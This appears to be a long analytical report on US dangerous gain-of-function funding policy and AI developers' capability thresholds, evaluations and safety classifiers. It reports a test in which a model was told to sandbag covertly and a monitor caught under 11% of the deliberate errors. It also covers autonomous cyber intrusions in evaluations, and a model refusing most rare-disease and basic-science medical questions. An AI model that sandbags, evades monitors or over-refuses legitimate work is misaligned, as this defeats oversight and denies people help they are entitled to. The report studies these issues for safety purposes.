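In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a single policy covering both kinds of review. The policy replaced the short list with "broad categories into which more pathogens might fall", including threats to crops and livestock, according to a New York Times report quoted in ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). A *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024) said more studies would need review, though fewer than under a proposal from the previous year.

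Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). But RAND's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* found that the 2024 policy left out a principle in earlier policies against building a pandemic pathogen that would probably never have caused a pandemic if researchers had not created it.

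The people who would have to apply the policy found it hard to use. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, studied a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants complained that the policy left key terms undefined or used them inconsistently. One said colleagues "literally don't know how to apply this", and another worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules differently. They asked for more precise definitions and practical examples.

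The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so the workshop can't show how common these problems were. But the participants included people whose job is to interpret such rules, and a definition that confuses them is unlikely to be clearer to a scientist who rarely reads it.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function" research. As Gillum and colleagues explain, biologists use "gain of function" for many routine techniques that alter genes to learn what they do, but the phrase has also come to mean experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts found the order's wording vague and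 too broad.

### The July 2026 definition

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy defines this as research that involves a biological agent, "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

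The seven outcomes, in plainer words, are:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable or better able to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
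- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Much of what the drafters described as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach" therefore consists of deleting the list of agents, as the commenter suggested in 2013. The 2024 policy had already made part of this change.

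The new policy drops two limits from the 2012 wording. The item on immunity had applied only to work "without clinical or agricultural justification", and the item on extinct agents had applied only to agents on the list. The consequences of a match changed more. Under the 2012 policy a match led to a review, which could lead to extra safeguards, but a project that meets the new policy's full definition can't receive federal money.

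The definition of a biological agent is broad enough to include bread mould. It covers any microorganism or infectious material, and any component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials. A project that made bread mould hardier would also achieve one of the seven outcomes, because it would increase the agent's stability.

Only the third element keeps that project out of the ban. The policy's examples of significant consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly, and trade losses in an important farm product. Smaller effects on several sectors, such as farming, health care and tourism, can count together. An "information hazard" can also count, so harm from the knowledge itself may be enough. But the policy attaches no probability to the word "could", and it has a footnote with instructions to weigh any contribution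 to medical treatments against the harm. Reviewers who agree on the scientific facts may therefore still disagree about whether a project meets the definition.

Some lists remain. The policy prohibits funding for research that involves foreign countries, institutions or individuals "of concern", and officials must update the list of these at least once a year. Separate regulations on who may possess certain dangerous pathogens still apply.

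### Prohibited research and "potential" research

The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for projects that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and cause the same kind of societal harm. Agencies may fund these projects only after an independent board has reviewed them to make sure they don't meet the definition of prohibited research. One board serves all agencies and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days.

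Under the policy, an experiment "has the potential" to produce an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen. The definition excludes experiments in which they would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely.

This creates a rough scale for experiments that could do serious societal harm. A project needs no board review if such an outcome is highly unlikely, needs review if the likelihood is non-trivial, and falls under the ban if the risk is substantial. A project that deliberately seeks one of the outcomes also falls under the ban, even if it will probably fail.

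The policy gives no figures for these boundaries and doesn't define "substantial risk". Even if experts agree that an outcome has a 5% chance of happening, one university could defend calling that highly unlikely and going ahead, another could defend sending the project to the board, and a third could defend treating it as prohibited.

Other passages make the boundary harder to find. Researchers should halt a funded project if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research, so even a chance of falling into the "potential" category is enough. Anyone proposing research in that category must also write a risk mitigation plan, but the definitions section describes this as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. The drafters may have meant that researchers should redesign the experiment until the danger is gone. These passages support the complaint by the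 American microbiologists' society, ASM (2026), that the difference between the two categories is "ambiguous as written".

Researchers must also keep checking after the work begins. If a project may have become prohibited research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency and their institution within 24 hours, even if nobody predicted the dangerous result. A researcher who fails to recognise such a result can be punished as severely as one who conceals it, by losing current funding and becoming ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

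### One project under the old and new tests

In a hypothetical example, a university team studies a common fungus that damages lettuce. The fungus isn't on any government list, and the team wants to know whether it could also threaten spinach. The table shows how the older policies and the new one apply to three versions of the project, and to a fourth that uses a listed agent.

| Version of the project | 2012 and 2014 policies | July 2026 policy |
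|---|---|---|
| The team tries to make the fungus able to infect spinach | No review, because the fungus is unlisted | Prohibited if the result could cause significant societal harm |
| The team only compares lettuce varieties, but experts see a non-trivial chance that the fungus will change hosts | No review | Board review if the change could cause such harm |
| The team compares lettuce varieties, and experts think a change of host highly unlikely | No review | No board review |
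| Another team tries to change the host range of a listed agent | Review, with funding possible under safeguards | Prohibited if the result could cause such harm |

The old test treats the first three versions alike because it considers only which fungus is involved. The new test separates them by aim and likelihood, which is an improvement if the experts can agree. The experts must also decide whether spinach is important enough to count, because the policy's example of economic harm refers to a commodity "of importance to the agriculture system". A reviewer in a region that grows a lot of spinach might decide differently from one elsewhere.

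Rewording the proposal shouldn't affect the result, because the new test depends on what the experiment would do. A team can't avoid it by calling the work a "crop resilience study" or by switching to a close relative of the fungus. But the researcher makes the first assessment and signs a statement about it. The funding agency checks the statement, and each year the board may audit up to 25% of the statements that report no concern.

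The policy is weaker against risks from information that comes from combining separate projects. Suppose one laboratory studies how the fungus survives on lettuce and another studies how spinach resists fungi. Neither tries to change the fungus, but someone who reads both papers may learn something that neither reveals alone. Agencies evaluate each proposal separately, and the policy has no counterpart to the compilation clause in the classification rules.

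### Objections from scientists and institutions

Even some supporters of stricter rules dislike the wording. Lipsitch has long wanted tighter controls and had praised the clarity of the 2024 policy, but he thought officials could implement the new one in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, *Science*).

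Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told Reardon that the policy was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The policy's text doesn't establish that intention, but it gives institutions a reason to be overcautious. The whole institution may lose its funding if it fails to report a dangerous project, whereas reporting a harmless one only takes time for paperwork and a review. The effect will be hard to measure because there is no record of the projects scientists decide not to propose.

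虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report, includes Gronvall's more basic objection that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. The policy requires only a judgement of likelihood, but experts' estimates are least reliable for the most novel experiments, where the danger may also be hardest to see.

The translation also describes 40 projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paused in 2025 under the executive order. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous epidemic. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with a pathogen. NIH used the order's wording rather than the July definition, which covers only research "with a biological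 agent" and so might not cover the antibody studies. The pauses still show how much research an outcome-based rule can stop when officials apply it cautiously.

Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to US standards, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. For research inside the United States, Segal would rather see investment in safe facilities and training than a ban. These reduce the risk of accidents but do much less to prevent the misuse of published results, the concern that originally led to the dual-use rules.

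### Guidance that institutions are waiting for

Much depends on how agencies explain the policy's terms. The policy requires them to issue guidance to research institutions within 120 days, or by 17 November 2026 if they count from the date on the document. Its introduction also gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance. The review board was due within 90 days.

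NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promises guidance within the 120 days and keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH's requirements and the review system are in place. NIH does not appear to have issued that guidance by early December. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) concerns a separate draft policy on laboratory safety, which would extend NIH's rules from engineered genetic material to all biohazards.

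Meanwhile, institutions have to prepare. Each needs a review committee and a designated contact, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies. They must assess all their life sciences research, including privately funded projects. Guidance with worked examples would help them most, since the definitions leave much to judgement and participants in the 2024 workshop asked for such guidance.

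### Computer designs and AI models

The policy treats a design on a computer differently from an organism in a laboratory. Purely computational research is "not prohibited", even if it uses software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. But the policy applies if a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on a computed design, and the result would fall into either category of dangerous research.

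In 2013 the White House science office had already asked whether its rules should cover computer experiments on the 15 listed agents. Two commenters supported the idea, and two others wanted more guidance if it went ahead, but the office left computation out. There is a good case for applying the rules only once someone plans to make the design, because a computer file can't infect anyone and most computational biology is harmless. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the science office will now convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

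Waiting until that stage makes other checks, such as the screening of DNA orders, more important. But a list of known sequences has the same weakness as a list of pathogens. Software that compared orders with known sequences of concern missed some AI-redesigned variants until its developers patched it. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found the patched tools effective but still called for alternative approaches.

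A U.S. DNA screening policy of November 2026 combines a list with other methods. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a federal standards institute will maintain the list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern, and will test the screening systems. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Records help identify risks from combining sequences, some of which would not raise concern in isolation, as a June 2026 open letter supporting mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping pointed out. But the requirements apply only to buyers with federal life sciences funding and the suppliers that serve them.

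The July policy has the same limit. It only encourages companies without federal life sciences funding to follow it, so its requirements don't cover many AI developers. Even a developer with such funding could run a model that answers biology questions without doing research "with a biological agent". The policy counts information hazards as a possible harm, but it has no rule about what a chatbot may explain, and developers apply their own dual-use categories to the answers.

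A scientist who asks a model for a design may therefore face no restriction under the policy until someone proposes to make it. If the scientist publishes the design, the policy applies to a federally funded laboratory that wants to make it, but not to a privately funded one with no federal grants. Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research, according to a footnote in the policy.

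AI models could also change which laboratory projects need review, because the test of non-trivial likelihood depends on what human experts would expect. Suppose experts consider a change of host highly unlikely in the lettuce project, but a model with a good record of predictions estimates a 20% chance. The policy doesn't require the team to consult the model. If they do, they would struggle to justify calling the outcome highly unlikely, and the project may need review even though the experiment and the rule haven't changed.

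Better predictions would answer part of Gronvall's objection, because researchers could identify more of the dangerous experiments before starting them. But a prediction detailed enough to justify stopping an experiment may also reveal much of what the experiment would have found.

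## Capability thresholds set by AI developers and lawmakers

AI developers have set limits on their models' abilities, though the federal biology policy sets none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards to a model or withhold it.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold to customers until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical" levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, some lower "tracked" levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which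 Anthropic says it can't follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes what Anthropic promises to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping at least its current protections on models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds.

### Biological and chemical thresholds

These thresholds specify who gets help, how much help they get, the baseline for comparison, and the harm the help could contribute to. The OpenAI rows below use the wording of the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical.

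| Threshold | Who gets the help | What help | Compared with | Toward what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons ("CB-1") | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Not stated | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
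| Google, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, new weapons ("CB-2") | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
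| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop a new threat, or completing the whole process without a human | Not stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated one made without human help |

Words like "significant" and "meaningful" don't specify how much a model must help people to cross a capability threshold. Suppose 1,000 beginners try to repair a mechanical watch, and 40 succeed with the tools of 2021 while 100 succeed with a new model. Someone could call that help significant because the success rate is two and a half times as high, or dispute it because 900 people still fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

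Google avoids this ambiguity by measuring uplift in expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. But that probability depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, so the same model could fall back below the threshold if fewer people wanted to.

Anthropic's CB-2 wording is more specific because an assessor can ask whether a well-funded team would still have to recruit a leading specialist. No one can test this directly, so the answer depends on expert opinion and tests of smaller skills.

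OpenAI sets its tiers only for chemical and biological threats. It leaves out nuclear threats because, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, where the secrecy rules for Restricted Data apply.

### Cyber attacks and automated AI research

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attacks depends only on what the assessed model can do, not on a comparison with a baseline such as a rival's model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Assessors still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well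 defended a "hardened" one must be.

Google defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, as it does for biology. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic tests these skills.

Thresholds for automated AI research are meant to give warning that AI might start to improve itself very quickly. One of Google's thresholds covers models that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. Another applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than historical rates, so it can't give warning before the acceleration starts.

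Anthropic also has two tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second test is whether the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A doubled rate would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, rather than an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

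Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. In the July revision, the company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Testing a model against a threshold

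Developers combine written tests, practical tasks, attacks by experts and occasional trials with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four written tests for the High biology threshold. OpenAI compares each result with an "indicative threshold" based on expert performance. For three tests, this is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts exceed. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge normally acquired through practice, it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

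| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in experts' own unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

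OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds and decided to treat it as High. Astra passed the tacit knowledge threshold only because OpenAI counted about 16 refusals or incomplete answers as correct. This cautious method estimates what the model could do if someone removed its refusals, but it may overstate the model's knowledge. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because they may now be too easy to show differences between new models.

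For the Critical biology threshold, OpenAI used four tests based on laboratory data, most of it unpublished. In one, a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function. Astra scored 0.40 on this test, below an indicative threshold of 0.60, and fell short on the other three. OpenAI acknowledged that three of the four cut-offs were difficult to set, and consulted 14 outside experts on those three.

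OpenAI examines a model more closely when it does well on automated tests, because good results don't prove that the model has crossed a threshold. Poor results can help rule that out, but only if the model isn't deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. These results show that Astra can underperform covertly when instructed, but they give no evidence that it did so in the real tests.

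The cyber evidence required more judgement. OpenAI's experts gave Astra general goals and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of a widely used browser that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold, but someone who required success against many fully protected systems could have concluded from the same results that it did not.

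### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can outscore virologists on a written test without enabling a beginner to do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial that the BioTIER paper cites, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do such work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

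For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours each weekday. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless carrier of the kind used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

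The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

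Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that AI made success less likely. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers chose its size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They later calculated that, because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would have raised a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%.

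The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. Some of these limits may have eased since then, because newer models are much more capable and users have more practice. However, an attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which the researchers provided to participants.

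On computer-based tasks, models helped novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems, and those with AI models scored higher than experts on several tests. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting all they could from them. Together, the two studies suggest that a threshold about making a weapon shouldn't rest on written tests alone. But a developer that waits for another trial may release several more models before it gets the results.

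### What developers concluded in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it classified the model as Critical for cyber attacks, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

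Marshall and colleagues report that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Gemini 3 Pro reached the "alert threshold", an early warning that a model may be approaching that level. Google added precautions to both models.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and below the threshold for automated research.

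The verdict on Mythos 5 depended on the wording of the threshold. CB-2 requires that a model be able to replace a leading specialist, and a model can significantly help an expert team without doing that. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, and Mythos 5 might well have met a definition like that. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for new weapons on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". The timing doesn't show that the company changed the wording to let the model pass, but outsiders have little way to check because Anthropic writes the definition, chooses the tests and decides the result.

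Other critics have raised the same concern. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says Google has improved its framework, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside organisations, run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments.

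The companies reply that nobody yet knows enough to write exact definitions. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. Anthropic dropped its fixed list of tests in 2024, arguing that such tests may miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then it had promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each more capable new model, so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone.

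This is a good reason to keep the tests flexible, but it doesn't explain why the developer should make the final decision. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

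OpenAI's treatment of Astra partly addresses the vagueness. If a company acts whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, uncertainty leads to more safeguards. Anthropic didn't apply that rule to CB-2. It kept the same biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, as on Fable 5. Crossing CB-2 would have required Anthropic to extend those safeguards to more kinds of use.

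### When the baseline moves

In the watch example, 60 more beginners succeed with the new model than with the tools of 2021. If a rival had already released a model that enabled 90 to succeed, the new model would add only 10 compared with that model, though its answers would be the same. If the rival then withdrew its model, the uplift would return to 60.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 raised the same problem. Developers avoid it when they measure capability against the fixed baselines of 2021, 2023 and a world without generative AI. But all three companies let competition influence what they do next. Google may accept the remaining risk of a release partly because a similar public model has weaker protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous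 system without comparable protections.

Anthropic no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models low regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development. If the overall risk from AI is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If this reason plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

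A developer that measures only how much risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' models can overlook how much the total has grown. Reporting both the added risk and the total would prevent this. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge high absolute risks even when it thinks its own contribution is small.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI websites and the AI summaries in search results for their internet group, and four of the 76 participants in that group still reported occasionally using AI to help with the study. Each year, researchers will find it harder to recruit novices who haven't learned from a model, or to find a version of the internet without AI-written text.

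### Legal definitions

Some laws describe the harm in numbers. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to show how it complies with California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU AI Act. OpenAI's combined definition of risk includes the possibility that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident.

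That is a much lower level of harm than in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. A model that could help someone cause 60 deaths, far fewer than the millions caused by COVID-19, would meet the numerical part of the definition. Anthropic handles the legal definitions in separate compliance documents and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy, so a company can call a risk catastrophic in one document and not in another.

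A numerical threshold defines how much harm counts, but someone still has to predict whether a model will contribute to that much harm. OpenAI divides the risks it covers under the two sets of rules into cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes actions by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. OpenAI wrote its own tiers for every category except manipulation, which has none yet. It thinks monitoring after release can address manipulation better than tests beforehand. The laws have made OpenAI explain its method, but the company still makes most of the judgements.

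The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would take those judgements away from developers. It has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), a Reason magazine article, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. The article's main objection is that existing systems already fit this description. A supporter could answer that a list of precursors must include abilities that appear before superintelligence, so some overlap with current models is likely.

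The overlap matters more in a ban than in a safety framework. A developer that sets its threshold too low adds safeguards earlier than necessary, but the bill could make a useful product illegal. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That might affect fewer products, but Anthropic's repeated revisions suggest it would be hard to write. Congress would have to amend the law to correct a definition that a company could fix within months.

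### Total effect and single answers

Capability thresholds cover paraphrase, composition and inference better than most other definitions because they measure what a person can achieve. The laboratory trial measured whether participants could grow cells, regardless of whether the model had quoted a textbook, translated one, combined ten papers or worked out the method itself.

But a developer applies its threshold to one model at a time, and people can use several. The AI group in the trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so the results measure the models' combined effect. Someone who used two models could exceed a threshold that neither model reaches alone.

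A threshold also gives little guidance on which answers to withhold. Participants with AI access each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial. Any benefit came from the answers combined, and most of them would have looked like ordinary biology teaching. OpenAI recognises this problem for cyber attacks, where a user can combine permitted steps from different sessions and accounts into something harmful. For biology, it is less worried about one harmful answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps.

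OpenAI can therefore decide that Astra needs biological safeguards without knowing whether it should answer a student's question about why some cells died. OpenAI's staff need separate rules for individual requests like that one.

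## Written rules for a classifier: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic first writes its rules for individual requests to Claude Fable 5 in ordinary language, in a document it calls a constitution. Classifiers trained on examples based on that document then apply the rules, so the limits users encounter can differ from the ones Anthropic wrote.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to help bicycle thieves. Its constitution might forbid "help with opening a bicycle lock that belongs to someone else" and permit "the history of locks, how they work, and help with the user's own lock".

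A classifier can't learn much from two sentences, so the developer has a language model write thousands of example requests, some forbidden and some permitted. For example, the rules forbid "How do I get my neighbour's bike lock off without the key?" but permit "How do I get my own bike lock off now that the key has snapped?" A classifier trained only on forbidden requests might learn to block any mention of a lock.

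*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open-weight classifier inspired by Anthropic's method. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. They also included both harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages, so that the classifier wouldn't treat a foreign language as a sign of harm. Across seven public tests, the smaller of its two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Astroware thinks most of the apparent misses are labelling mistakes in the tests.

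The developer then decides how cautious the trained classifier should be. Anthropic has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. In the bicycle example, a classifier with a wide margin would block the question about the snapped key. The margin limits the damage when someone finds a gap in the classifier, because a small gap may let through only requests that were probably harmless. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than it gave any earlier model.

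When a classifier blocks a request, the system normally passes it to a less capable model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user usually still gets an answer, so a false positive does less harm than it would if the system refused outright. The fallback also means that the rule withholds only what Fable 5 could add, since Opus may still discuss the subject within its own safeguards.

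### Biology questions at launch

Anthropic "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company believed the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Building a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, partly because the same work can serve medicine or do harm. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

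In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rule this broad blocked. They put 6,845 questions from eight biomedical tests to Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, and marked the answers against fixed keys. They counted refusals separately from mistakes. Fable 5 refused questions on six of the eight tests.

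| Test | Questions | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| Microscope images of tissue (PathVQA) | 171 | 41.5% |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text (MedXpertQA) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams with images (MedXpertQA MM) | 400 | 8.0% |

The other three models refused no more than 0.4% of the questions on any of the text tests. Fable 5 got 96.6% of the licensing exam questions it answered right, so it did not lack knowledge. Counting refusals as misses, it missed 258 questions on that exam, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly. The refused questions were mostly on basic science. The preclinical part of the exam supplied 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused, but only 45.1% of those it answered.

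For the rare-disease test, the researchers told Fable 5 that it was a clinical decision support system, listed a patient's symptoms, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 cases. When the researchers removed the opening statement about its role and asked again about those cases, it still refused 1,011.

The kind of disease affected the refusal rate much more than the framing did. In the repeat run, the refusal rate was 99.7% for a group of cases dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. It was 48.8% for a group in which the answered cases were nearly all autoimmune diseases of adults. (The paper attributes these rates to the first run, but together they give the total for the second.) The pattern had exceptions. Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, but refused a third from the same source.

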